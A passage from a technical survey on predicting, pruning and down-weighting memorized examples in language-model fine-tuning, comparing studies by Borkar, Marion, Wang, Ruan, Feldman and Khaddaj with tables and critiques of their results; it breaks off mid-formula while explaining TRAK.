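L(θ) is the loss with the base model's parameters θ. To measure the one-step changes, Borkar and colleagues take a single training step on one sequence with a step size η of 0.00002, compute the new loss, and discard the update. The drop in loss approximates the simplest form of the sequence's self-influence.

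Memorized sequences tend to be compressible and unsurprising, and their loss falls by a larger fraction in one step. For example, a vehicle dealer's disclaimer had an initial loss of 0.157 in Pythia 1.4B, which fell by 0.0072, or 4.6%. A fragment of Python test code had an initial loss of 1.943, which fell by 0.0020, or 0.1%. The model memorized both during fine-tuning, but the second is much harder to predict from these features.

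The classifier learns from examples with known outcomes, which come from one ordinary fine-tuning run. Borkar and colleagues fine-tune the base model for one epoch on a million sequences of 128 tokens. They then prompt it with the first 50 tokens of each sequence and record whether it reproduces the next 50 exactly. The classifier is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, small trees of yes-or-no questions about the features, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. Because memorized sequences are rare, it trains on all of them and on three times as many non-memorized sequences drawn at random.

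Borkar and colleagues exclude fine-tuning sequences that the base model can already reproduce, because fine-tuning did not cause that memorization. In their main tests, they also remove exact and near duplicates from the classifier's data. Otherwise, the classifier could do well just by recognizing text that occurs many times.

### How accurate the ranking is

The table shows results for Qwen-2.5 1.5B, one of three models of similar size in the study. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen memorized sequence gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sequence that wasn't memorized, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The last four columns come from a separate fine-tuning run on a million new sequences, with duplicates left in. They give the percentage of all memorized sequences that a developer would find by inspecting the top of the ranking.

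| Dataset | Memorized | AUC | Top 1%, perplexity alone | Top 1%, classifier | Top 5%, classifier | Top 10%, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.034% | 0.991 | 87.3 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| PG-19 (books) | 0.061% | 0.994 | 69.4 | 85.4 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 0.82% | 0.991 | 50.9 | 71.5 | 88.1 | 96.7 |
| The Stack (code) | 3.97% | 0.972 | 24.2 | 29.3 | 75.6 | 86.0 |
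| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 4.60% | 0.899 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 24.8 | 37.1 |
| Enron (emails) | 2.94% | 0.892 | | | | |

Enron has no recall figures because the first run used up the whole collection. On the six datasets, AUC ranged from 0.900 to 0.999 for Pythia 1.4B and from 0.850 to 0.996 for Llama-3.2 1B.

Even when AUC is high, most flagged sequences can be ones the model didn't memorize. In FineWeb, the top 1% contained nearly all the memorized sequences, but only 2.4% of the sequences in it were memorized. In The Stack, where memorization is common, 58.5% of the top 1% were memorized. Recall is lowest on WildChat, where a developer who inspected a tenth of the data would still miss more than 60% of what the model memorizes.

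Ranking by the base model's perplexity alone needs no labels or preliminary fine-tuning run. It did surprisingly well on web pages, and for Pythia on WildChat it did no worse than the classifier. The classifier's advantage was largest on OpenWebMath, where it raised recall in the top 1% from 39.1% to 73.5% for Pythia. Compressibility was by far the weakest feature, with an AUC between 0.46 and 0.78 when used alone. On WildChat's chatbot conversations with duplicates left in, duplicate counts and compressibility together came close to the full classifier, with an AUC of about 0.95 compared with about 0.97 for all the features.

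The randomly chosen examples that Borkar and colleagues print are mostly boilerplate, such as cookie notices, Project Gutenberg headers and machine-generated code, along with famous passages like Bible verses. To find out why the model memorizes only some sequences, they matched each memorized sequence with non-memorized ones that had a similar starting loss and one-step drop. The memorized sequences usually shared far more phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data. Among the fast-learned sequences in OpenWebMath, eight-token phrases from a memorized continuation occurred a median of 4,700 times elsewhere in that data, compared with 35 for their non-memorized matches. Removing near-duplicate sequences does not eliminate this repetition, because the shared phrases occur in otherwise different sequences.

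In the earlier example of the licence header and the lone Faroese question, this classifier would presumably flag the header. The classifier is meant to prevent recitation, and a low risk score does not mean that the rest of the data could replace an example.

### From 0.5B to 14B

Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5B to 14B, on the same data. They then trained a classifier on the labels from one size and tested it on the labels from another. The last column of this table shows how well a classifier did when it was trained and tested on labels from the 14B model.

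| Dataset | 0.5B labels, predicting 14B | 14B labels, predicting 0.5B | 14B labels, predicting 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.988 |
| The Stack | 0.909 | 0.971 | 0.909 |
| WildChat | 0.734 | 0.827 | 0.809 |

On The Stack, a classifier trained on the 0.5B model's labels predicted the 14B model's memorization as well as one trained on the 14B model's own labels. Its AUC was 0.909, compared with 0.969 for predicting the 0.5B model's memorization, because the 14B model is harder to predict with either set of labels. Using the 0.5B model's labels in place of the 14B model's reduced accuracy somewhat on FineWeb and more on WildChat.

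Predicting a smaller model's memorization from a larger model's works better than the reverse, probably because the larger model memorizes most of what the smaller one does and more. The 14B model memorized 93 to 95% of what the 0.5B model did, along with many sequences that the 0.5B model did not. A classifier trained on the larger model's labels therefore learns from a wider range of memorized text. Cutting the 14B model's memorized examples down to the 0.5B model's count barely changed the result (0.967 instead of 0.970 on The Stack), so the number of labels is not the reason. The result also held when every sequence that both models had memorized was removed from the training labels.

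A classifier can also work on new kinds of text and on other model families. For Pythia, classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on another had an average AUC of 0.961 when the test set was not WildChat, compared with 0.977 when trained and tested on the same dataset. Across families, the average was 0.924, compared with 0.964 within a family. This is consistent with the finding that different families memorize different sequences. The classifier learns a rule about features, and because the feature values come from each family's own base model, the same rule picks out different sequences in each family.

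### Why precision rises and recall falls with size

Borkar and colleagues fitted the share of sequences memorized, m, to a power law in the number of parameters N:

m ∝ N^b

The exponent b was 0.43 for The Stack, 0.39 for WildChat and 0.83 for FineWeb, so a model ten times larger memorizes about 2.7, 2.5 and 6.8 times as much of these datasets, respectively. The estimates are rough because they come from only five model sizes, and the 95% interval for The Stack's exponent runs from 0.15 to 0.72.

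Earlier work on pretrained models found a log-linear pattern, in which each tenfold increase in model size adds a fixed amount to the memorization rate instead of multiplying it. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) also reports a nearly log-linear rise, with rates that differ greatly between model families. The power law fits all three fine-tuning datasets better, but five points are too few to determine the shape of the curve.

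The growth in memorization changes how useful a fixed inspection budget is. The next table assumes that a developer inspects the 10,000 riskiest of a million sequences. Borkar and colleagues measured the precision and recall, and the approximate counts follow from those measurements.

| Dataset | Model | Memorized in total | Memorized in the top 10,000 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
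| The Stack | 0.5B | 18,000 | 5,270 | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| The Stack | 14B | 81,000 | 7,100 | 71.0% | 8.8% |
| WildChat | 0.5B | 42,000 | 3,430 | 34.3% | 8.1% |
| WildChat | 14B | 153,000 | 7,200 | 72.0% | 4.7% |
| FineWeb | 0.5B | 100 | 100 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| FineWeb | 14B | 1,800 | 1,430 | 14.3% | 80.9% |

When the data contains more memorized sequences, more of them rank in the top 10,000, so precision rises. Recall falls on The Stack because the total number of memorized sequences grows much faster than the number in the top 10,000. Even a perfect ranking could place only about 12% of the 14B model's 81,000 memorized sequences in the top 10,000. Inspecting ten times as many sequences raises recall to 57.7%.

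Borkar and colleagues attribute both trends to the rising memorization rate, but a higher rate cannot explain the fall in recall on FineWeb. The 14B model memorized only about 1,800 of the FineWeb sequences, which would all fit in the top 10,000, so the ranking must have got worse. That result comes from a single fine-tuning run of the 14B model, and the fitted decline for FineWeb is not clearly different from zero.

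The counts also show how much the ranking improves on simply listing the sequences the 0.5B model has memorized. The 14B model memorizes nearly all of the sequences on that list, but they make up only about a fifth of what it memorizes in The Stack and a twentieth in FineWeb.

### Removing the riskiest sequences

To test whether the predictions are useful in practice, Borkar and colleagues used them to rank the fine-tuning data for Qwen-2.5 1.5B, removed the riskiest 1, 5 or 10%, and fine-tuned the model again. As a baseline, they removed 10% at random. The table gives the percentage of sequences memorized.

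| Dataset | Full data | Top 1% removed | Top 5% removed | Top 10% removed | Random 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 0.039 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.040 |
| PG-19 | 0.072 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 0.067 |
| OpenWebMath | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| The Stack | 3.72 | 3.04 | 2.02 | 1.87 | 3.65 |
| WildChat | 4.87 | 4.32 | 3.55 | 2.90 | 4.54 |

Removing 1% of the data eliminated almost all memorization for web pages and books, but removing 10% only halved it for code. Three repetitions of the code experiment with different random seeds gave almost the same result. The recall figures suggest a larger reduction, since the top 10% of The Stack contained 86% of the memorized sequences in the separate test. The two tests may count memorized sequences differently, or the model may have memorized other sequences once the riskiest were removed.

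The model lost little ability after the top 10% was removed. The largest rise in perplexity on unseen text from the same source was 1.6%, on WildChat. Accuracy on each of five standard benchmarks, which test skills such as common-sense reasoning and elementary science, changed by at most 1.7 points. Some of these changes were improvements, and many were within the benchmarks' margin of error.

The perplexity result is more convincing, because fine-tuning on raw code or old books was unlikely to change scores on a science benchmark much. Borkar and colleagues do not report perplexity or benchmark scores after random removal, so we can't tell from their results whether the flagged sequences were less useful than average. They wanted to reduce recitation, and separate evidence is needed that pruning can make a model more capable.

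### What the target model still has to do

The small model replaces the larger one only for labeling. Borkar and colleagues state that the features come from the target's own base model in the tests across model families, and the tests across sizes appear to work the same way. A developer who trains the classifier on labels from the 0.5B model must therefore still run every candidate sequence through the 14B base model and compute its gradient. Borkar and colleagues report no test in which the 0.5B model also supplied the features. Memorized sets are nested within a family, which gives some reason to think this could work, but that overlap does not establish that an example influences small and large models alike.

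Computing the features takes about as many operations as one epoch of fine-tuning. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a gradient takes 6 operations per parameter per token and measuring the loss again after the step takes 2, compared with 6 for ordinary training, but the features use only 100 of the 128 tokens in each sequence. Running a separate update for every sequence probably also uses the hardware less efficiently. Over the whole project, Borkar and colleagues estimate about 1,100 GPU hours for the features and 370 for all the fine-tuning and memorization tests, with most of the feature time going to the 7B and 14B models.

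A developer who plans a single epoch could instead fine-tune the target on everything, test which text it reproduces, remove that text and fine-tune again. This would take roughly the same compute and give exact labels for the first run. Prediction becomes more attractive if fine-tuning will last several epochs, although all the labels in the study came from one-epoch runs. Perplexity and loss variance need no gradient, so they take much less compute, about a third of an epoch's worth.

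Borkar and colleagues tested removing sequences only at 1.5B, with a classifier for that model. Nobody has yet shown that removing sequences using a 0.5B model's labels reduces memorization in a 14B model. The study also covers only fine-tuning on raw text. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, may behave differently because its examples have a fixed format and developers often repeat them for several epochs.

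### Methods that begin training the target

Two other approaches avoid transfer between models by starting to fine-tune the target model and looking for early signs of memorization. In *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 7B models to choose among fixed answers. They pause training when the median loss has fallen by 95%, because by then the model has learned the simple patterns but has not yet memorized the difficult examples.

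At that point they take the model's internal representation of each question, a long list of numbers, and measure how well it fits the assigned answer. If questions with similar representations usually have a different answer, they treat the example as an outlier and predict that the model will memorize it. Their best measure reached an AUC of about 0.78 for one model on a multiple-choice test. With the default threshold, the method caught 65.8% of memorized examples on average and wrongly flagged 23.3% of the others. In one setting, only 2.8% of examples were memorized, and at that rate about one in thirteen flagged examples would be memorized.

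Dentan and colleagues predict that the model will memorize examples with a high loss, while Borkar and colleagues find that it memorizes text with a low loss. Both can be right because they define memorization differently. Dentan and colleagues measure how easily an attacker can tell that an example was in the training set, by comparing the model with 100 others trained on different subsets. They found that this measure correlates strongly with counterfactual memorization, which can rank examples in the opposite order to verbatim memorization.

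The method is quick compared with training 100 models, but not compared with the fine-tuning itself. Training for 0.2 to 0.4 of an epoch and then running the model over all the data takes about two thirds as long as the full fine-tuning, which lasted one epoch. The developer can continue training from the pause, but removing the flagged examples and starting again means discarding the training already done.

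Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, cover instruction tuning with models from 1.4B to 70B parameters. They fine-tuned on up to 5,000 examples for as many as eight epochs, and measured how many four- to six-token phrases from the true continuation appeared anywhere in the model's output. Examples that the model reproduced in full usually scored higher than others one epoch earlier. Stopping when the average score reached 20% cut verbatim memorization from 21.8% to 9.8% in Pythia 12B and from 25.7% to 11.6% in Llama 3 70B. In both cases, task performance was about 8% below the best result without early stopping.

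Adding a penalty to the training loss worked better, reducing memorization in Pythia 12B to 6.5% with performance 4.3% below the best. The penalty applies only to phrases on which the new model has become much more confident than the original, so training requires running both models. Neither method changes the choice of training data.

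## Dropping, keeping or down-weighting memorized examples

Removing sequences for privacy succeeds if the model recites less of its training data and performs no worse. Selecting data to make a model more capable is harder, because a model trained on the selected data must outperform one trained on a random subset, and ideally one trained on the full pool.

### Pruning web text by verbatim memorization

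In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in pretraining. They cut 7.6 billion tokens of filtered web pages into sequences of 2,048 tokens and ranked the sequences by three scores. The first is the memorization score that Biderman and colleagues used for Pythia. A reference model, used only for scoring, generates 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt from the sequence, and the score is the share of generated tokens that match the original.

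The second score is the reference model's perplexity on the whole sequence. The third is EL2N, the "error L2-norm". At each position, let ŷ be the model's list of probabilities for every possible token, and y a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Then

EL2N = average over positions of ‖ŷ − y‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the model gives 0.9 to the correct token and 0.1 to a single wrong one, that position contributes 0.14.

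Marion and colleagues ranked the data by each score and kept the lowest, middle or highest 10, 30, 50 or 70%. They pretrained a new model of 124 million parameters on each subset. Every model trained for 8,000 steps, enough for about 4.4 passes over the full data or about 15 passes over a 30% subset. Pruning therefore changed what the model trained on but not how long it trained.

The perplexity scores came from reference models of 124M, 6B, 13B and 52B parameters, and the EL2N scores from 124M models. Marion and colleagues do not state the size of the model behind the memorization scores, only that it had been trained on the full training set.

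Perplexity worked better than memorization or EL2N for selecting training data. Training on the middle half of the 52B model's perplexity ranking gave a test perplexity 0.97% better than training on everything, and training on the middle 30% gave one 0.80% better. Memorization scores worked best when used to keep the least memorized sequences, but no subset chosen this way beat the full data. With half the data, the best memorization subset was 1.77% worse than the best perplexity subset. Overall, memorization and EL2N did about as well as random selection.

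Marion and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on six language-understanding tasks. On one, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the model pretrained on the least memorized 30% scored 78.5%, compared with 78.2% for the full data and 77.3% for a random 30%. They call this the best result on that task, but their table shows 79.2% for an EL2N subset. On the other five tasks, the difference from the full-data model was within about one standard deviation of repeated runs.

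The memorization score may have failed because it is too coarse. It is based on only 32 of the 2,048 tokens in each sequence, less than 2%, and can take only 33 values. Marion and colleagues left the marks for every tenth percentile out of their plot of the scores because the marks overlapped so much. A large part of the data must therefore have had nearly the same score. Keeping "the least memorized half" would then mean choosing more or less at random among tied examples.

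High scores are also ambiguous. Ghosh and colleagues tested OLMo-1B, which was trained on a different dataset, on 10,000 sequences that Pythia 1B had memorized. OLMo-1B did at least as well as Pythia on 38.5% of them, so many of these sequences were predictable even to a model with different training data.

Pruning with perplexities from the 52B reference model gave results 2.2% better than the best obtained with the 124M model. This is discouraging for small proxies, although the reference model's training data also mattered. Pruning with a 124M model trained on Wikipedia gave results 0.69% better than pruning with one trained on web pages. A reference model checkpoint from 55% of the way through training worked about as well as the finished model, but one from 14% was much less useful.

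### Removing code that the base model already predicts

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a clearer benefit from pruning in fine-tuning in *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck*. They used OriGen, a set of 222,075 instructions with solutions in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They hypothesize that a base model that has already memorized much of this data starts from a poor position that is hard to improve with ordinary fine-tuning.

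They measured memorization in the base model, before any fine-tuning, with a score called Min-K% Prob. The score is the average loss on the K% of tokens to which the model gives the lowest probabilities. With K at 20 and an example of ten tokens, only the two least likely tokens count. If their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25, their losses are 0.69 and 1.39, and the score is 1.04. A low score counts as strong memorization because it means the model gives fairly high probabilities to even the least likely tokens.

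Wang and colleagues removed 10 to 40% of the examples, starting with the most memorized, and fine-tuned on the rest. They measured success with Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes the tests. For DeepSeek-Coder 7B, removing 10% gave the best Pass@1, substantially higher than with the full data, but removing 30% gave the best Pass@5. For CodeLlama 7B, Pass@1 peaked when they removed about 20%.

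These differences are a problem for finding the right share with a small proxy. The two models are about the same size and were trained on the same data, yet they did best with different shares. To find the best share for a new target, a developer would have to fine-tune that target several times.

Wang and colleagues therefore prefer to keep all the data and add a penalty during training. It follows the information bottleneck principle, which seeks an internal representation Z of the input X that minimizes

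I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

Here, I is mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), Y is the correct output, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term discourages the model from encoding input-specific details, and the second preserves the information needed for the answer. The table gives percentages for human-written problems. The last column counts a problem only if all ten generated programs pass.

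| Model | Fine-tuning | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | All ten pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | none | 34.6 | 44.2 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | full data | 42.6 | 57.8 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | full data with penalty | 52.0 | 55.8 | 48.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | none | 17.6 | 29.5 | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 7B | full data | 46.2 | 44.0 | 43.6 |
| CodeLlama 7B | full data with penalty | 49.7 | 46.8 | 45.5 |

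The penalty made DeepSeek-Coder much more consistent but slightly less likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. The rows for the fine-tuned CodeLlama must contain an error, because they show a lower success rate with ten attempts than with one, which is impossible.

The pruning result is weaker evidence about memorization than it appears. Wang and colleagues used biographies of fictional authors as a reference for text the model cannot have memorized, and the code had much lower scores than the biographies. But code follows strict rules and repeats itself, so it would be easier to predict than biographies even if the model had never seen either. The pruned examples may just have been the easy ones, which would fit Marion and colleagues' finding that the easiest part of a dataset is the least useful by all three of their scores. Wang and colleagues also compare pruning only with training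 on the full data, not with randomly removing the same share, so some of the improvement could have come from training on less data.

### Giving memorized tokens less weight

Pruning happens once, before training, but what a model has memorized changes from one epoch to the next. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tracked this change in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 worked mathematics problems. Between epochs 3 and 10, accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, rose only from 75.6% to 76.4%, while the model's perplexity on the test set's reference solutions rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level. The model had come to assign very little probability to valid solutions that differed from its own.

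Ruan and colleagues call this state over-memorization. It harmed the model's performance in ways that GSM8K accuracy did not measure. Average accuracy on six other mathematics benchmarks fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. When they started the model's answer with a harmless opening sentence, GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 4 points at epoch 10, compared with 1.5 points at epoch 3.

Their remedy, Memorization-Aware Reweighting, multiplies the loss of each token by one minus the probability p that the model currently gives it:

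loss = sum over tokens of (1 − p) × (−log p)

The table applies this to an invented answer of three tokens.

| Token | p | Ordinary loss | Weight | Weighted loss | Share of ordinary total | Share of weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 22.7% | 14.3% |
| Third | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.07 | 75.6% | 85.6% |

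These probabilities come from the model being trained as it processes each token, so the method needs no proxy model or separate scoring run. Like other forms of reweighting, it doesn't save training compute.

The next table compares reweighting with ordinary fine-tuning. A "merged" model is one whose parameters are the average of those from epochs 3 and 10. The last column leaves out one of the six other benchmarks, the science and mathematics part of MMLU.

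| Training | GSM8K | MATH | Six other benchmarks | Without MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, epoch 3 | 75.6 | 28.9 | 60.2 | 68.6 |
| Ordinary, epoch 10 | 76.4 | 28.5 | 58.1 | 67.4 |
| Ordinary, merged | 78.5 | 31.4 | 61.4 | 70.0 |
| Reweighted, epoch 3 | 76.7 | 29.2 | 60.2 | 68.8 |
| Reweighted, epoch 10 | 76.4 | 29.6 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Reweighted, merged | 77.1 | 31.2 | 62.5 | 70.3 |

At epoch 10, reweighting was 2.8 points better on average across the six other benchmarks and had less than half the test perplexity. More than half of that gain came from MMLU, where the score rose from 12.0% to 21.4%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among MMLU's four options, which suggests that the models often failed to answer in the expected form. The gain may therefore reflect formatting more than mathematics.

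Without MMLU, the advantage at epoch 10 falls to 1.4 points, and the advantage over stopping at epoch 3 nearly disappears. Merging two ordinary checkpoints improved the results more than reweighting did, without changing the training loss. Reweighting seems most useful as protection when a developer has to train for many epochs.

Ghosh and colleagues make a similar adjustment to whole examples. After each epoch, they measure what share of a held-out set the model now predicts worse than it did one epoch earlier. They then leave out the same share of the training strings, those with the lowest loss, and bring a string back if the model starts to forget it. On an artificial language, this gave a lower test loss and less memorization than keeping a fixed third of the data by perplexity, as Marion and colleagues had done. The benefit was smaller on real text. When they trained a 1.5B model from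 scratch on web pages in five languages, it needed less data and its loss varied less across the test set, but its average loss was slightly higher.

*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) uses memorization to decide when to repeat data. It estimates how long the model takes to begin forgetting an example and how long it takes to begin overfitting. It recommends waiting at least the shorter of these times before using the example again. The experiments cover only one 100-million-parameter model trained on mathematics.

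Adjusting the weights during training suits the two examples in the earlier fine-tuning pool. After a few copies of the licence header, the model predicts it well, and the remaining copies get little weight. The lone Faroese answer keeps nearly its full weight until the model learns it. But a garbled answer also keeps its full weight for as long as the model fails to learn it.

### The long-tail argument for keeping them

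The main argument for keeping memorized examples comes from Feldman's theory of the long tail. Many kinds of input are individually rare but common in total. Suppose users ask a chatbot about 1,000 rare subjects, each accounting for one question in 10,000, and the training data contains 10,000 examples drawn at random in the same proportions. About 370 of the subjects will appear in the data exactly once. A model that learns nothing from examples that appear only once will fail on these subjects, which make up 3.7% of all questions, unless it learned the answers in pretraining.

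Some one-off examples are mistakes, which the training algorithm can't distinguish from examples of rare subjects. Memorizing all the one-off examples is still better, as Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet experiment suggested, because few test questions resemble any particular mistake.

Ghosh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for language models. When their model's test loss was lowest, it had counterfactually memorized nearly all the training strings from a highly varied artificial language and a sizable share of those from a more repetitive one. Avoiding memorization entirely would have meant stopping training before the model had learned either language as well as it could.

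The argument so far applies when test questions resemble single training examples. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, extend it to questions that combine several rare features. They analyze a linear model, which predicts a number by adding up a value for each feature of the input. Suppose the correct output for one training example is 8, and the model has learned from other data that the example's common features are worth 5 in total. Its one rare feature must then be worth 3. If a second example shows in the same way that another rare feature is worth 2, the model can handle an input with both, even if no training example contains both. If the training outputs contain random noise of variance σ², the expected squared error for a combination of t such features grows roughly as σ²t.

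Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on small image networks that had to add the values of three pictured symbols. Most symbols were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from other alphabets, with assigned values from 0 to 9, that each appeared only once in the training data. Each test input contained two of these ten characters, a combination that never occurred in training. To prevent memorization, they trained a second set of networks with strong weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero. The table gives the test loss.

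| Network | With memorization | With strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Adds one output per picture | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear layer over the pictures' features | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two layers over the pictures' features | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Processes all three pictures together | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Memorization helped the networks that process each picture separately but barely helped the network that mixes the pictures starting at the first layer, so the benefit depends on the model's design.

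The test is narrow because its inputs contained the same character images as the training data, so the networks never had to recognize a new drawing of a rare character. Strong weight decay also affects much more than memorization, so it may have made those networks worse for other reasons. Zhou and colleagues note that memorization can hurt composition if the rare examples are mislabelled or if a rare feature occurs alongside an unrelated one by chance.

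### Pruning so that the model memorizes more

Keeping everything works only if the model has room for it. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) study what happens when the facts in the training data contain more information than the model can hold. "Memorizing" here means learning a fact well enough to give it correctly, rather than reciting a passage.

An estimate cited in *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) puts a language model's capacity at roughly two bits of knowledge per parameter. A model with 110 million parameters could then hold about 220 million bits, or 11 million facts if each takes 20 bits, enough to pick out one name among a million. Ye and colleagues show that when a model is given more facts than it can hold, such as 20 million in this example, it learns fewer than its capacity allows, and that the shortfall is worse when some facts appear far more often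 than others. A likely reason is that the model stores many facts only partly, which lowers the training loss but still produces wrong answers.

One selection method uses the training loss to find facts that take up capacity without the model learning them. It drops those facts and evens out how often the rest appear, so that rare but learnable facts get more emphasis. On partly synthetic data, this raised accuracy to the capacity limit. A 110-million-parameter model pretrained on Wikipedia text learned 1.3 times as many facts with selection as with ordinary training, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on all the data. The smaller model's general language ability did not suffer.

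Feldman's two positions are compatible. According to the long-tail argument, models should memorize rare examples, and *Cram Less to Fit More* removes some facts so that the model can memorize more of the others.

The method relies on the loss of the model being trained, and the loss of a smaller proxy could be misleading. At two bits per parameter, a 7B target has fourteen times the capacity of a 0.5B proxy, so many facts that don't fit in the proxy would fit in the target. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) compares a model of limited capacity to someone packing a knapsack, who must choose which items are worth their space. The best choice can change abruptly with the size of the knapsack, so a data mixture that is good for a small model may be poor for a large one.

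### Choosing between the policies

Dropping examples is the right policy when the rest of the data can replace them. This is usually true of duplicates and boilerplate, which a verbatim test finds well, and probably of examples that the base model already predicts almost perfectly. Dropping examples also requires plenty of data. In a study of image classifiers cited by Marion and colleagues, Sorscher and colleagues found that training on only the hardest examples works better than training on only the easiest when data is abundant, but worse when it is scarce.

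A high counterfactual memorization score is by itself a reason to keep an example, because it means the model does not learn the same thing from the other data. Examples with wrong answers are the exception, so a developer who suspects many errors should check the high-scoring examples by other means, such as running the code or having a person read them, and remove only those that fail.

Down-weighting makes sense when the developer trusts the data but plans to repeat it many times. With one to three epochs, there is little over-memorization to prevent, and stopping early or merging checkpoints is simpler.

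Pruning to save capacity matters mostly when pretraining small models. A fine-tuning pool of 50 million tokens with an average loss of 1 nat per token contains about 72 million bits of new information for the model. At an estimated two bits per parameter, a 7B model can hold about 14 billion bits, although pretraining has used part of that. Limited capacity is therefore rarely a good reason to drop a rare but correct example in ordinary fine-tuning.

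## Whether training data affects small and large models alike

A large model reproduces most of the training text that a smaller one from the same family does, but the two could still benefit from different training data. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this by pretraining language models of several sizes on the same ten datasets and checking whether those that were good for the small models were also good for the large one.

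### Ten datasets and six tests

The large reference model had 760 million parameters, and the proxies had about 40 million or more. Each model trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of compute. Smaller models therefore trained on less text. The reference model took about 370 times as much compute as the smallest proxy, although it had only about 19 times as many parameters.

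One of the ten datasets was a random sample of a broad text mixture. Five others each contained one type of text: arXiv papers, other academic articles, books, Wikipedia, or Markdown files from code repositories. Selection methods produced the remaining four, one of which consisted of the examples that the method from *DsDm* (2024) rated most harmful to performance on a reading test.

Khaddaj and colleagues measured every model's loss on six test sets. For each test set, they plotted the large model's loss against the proxy's, with one point for each of the ten training datasets. R² is the share of the variation in the large model's loss that a straight line fitted to those points accounts for.

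| Test set | What it contains | R², 57M proxy | R², smallest proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | web pages | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag | choosing how a description continues | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA | predicting the last word of a passage | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| TriviaQA | general knowledge questions | 0.97 | |
| The Pile | a broad mixture of text | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| SQuAD | questions about a Wikipedia passage | 0.65 | 0.46 |

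The 57M proxy used 175 times less compute than the reference model, though an appendix instead describes the small model in this comparison as having 82 million parameters and using 85 times less compute. Khaddaj and colleagues name SQuAD and TriviaQA as the two tests on which the smallest proxy failed, but they give no R² for TriviaQA.

The R² values are high partly because the ten datasets were so different. A model trained only on Markdown files will predict web pages badly at any size, and one or two such extreme points can push R² close to 1. Developers usually have to choose between much more similar datasets, which is harder.

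### Proxies that do no better than guessing

On HellaSwag and on COPA, another multiple-choice test, some proxies answered no more accurately than chance, yet their losses still correlated closely with those of the large model. Loss can improve even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose a proxy gives the right ending of a HellaSwag item a probability of 0.20 after training on one dataset and 0.24 after training on another, while a wrong ending stays at 0.30. The proxy picks the wrong ending both times, so its accuracy is the same, but its loss falls from 1.61 to 1.43. A proxy therefore doesn't have to be good at a task to be useful for comparing datasets, as long as the developer compares losses.

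These results concern the average loss over a whole test set. Agreement on individual test examples varied more. With the 57M proxy, it was high for the great majority of HellaSwag items but much weaker for many SQuAD questions. A developer therefore has less reason to trust a small model to predict how a dataset will affect one particular answer than to predict its effect on average loss.

A data selection method has to estimate the value of each training example separately, so it depends on small and large models agreeing about individual examples. The ten datasets differed from one another in billions of tokens, and two models could rank them identically but still disagree about which Wikipedia articles are useful.

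### Linear datamodels and how to score them

To estimate the value of single training examples, Khaddaj and colleagues used datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, had introduced. A datamodel predicts the result of training on any subset D of the data, for one fixed test example z, without doing the training. The linear version gives each training example i a fixed weight τᵢ and adds up the weights of the examples in the subset:

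predicted loss on z = constant + sum of τᵢ over all i in D

Each weight is an influence score, because it estimates how much including example i changes the loss on z.

The most direct way to find the weights is to train many models on random subsets of the data and fit the weights to the models' outputs by regression. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small image networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. On new random halves, the regressions' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the networks' average outputs, so a simple sum can closely describe the effect of training data. However, regression requires at least thousands of models, and training that many language models takes far too much compute.

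Khaddaj and colleagues instead used an approximation called TRAK, which needs only a few trained models. It treats the trained network as if its output changed linearly with its parameters, and then applies a known formula for the effect of leaving out one example. It also compresses each gradient to a shorter list of numbers by random projection. In the language experiments, a gradient with hundreds of millions of entries became a list of 15,360. If φ(z) is the compressed gradient for the test example and Φ is the table of compressed gradients for all training examples, the scores are

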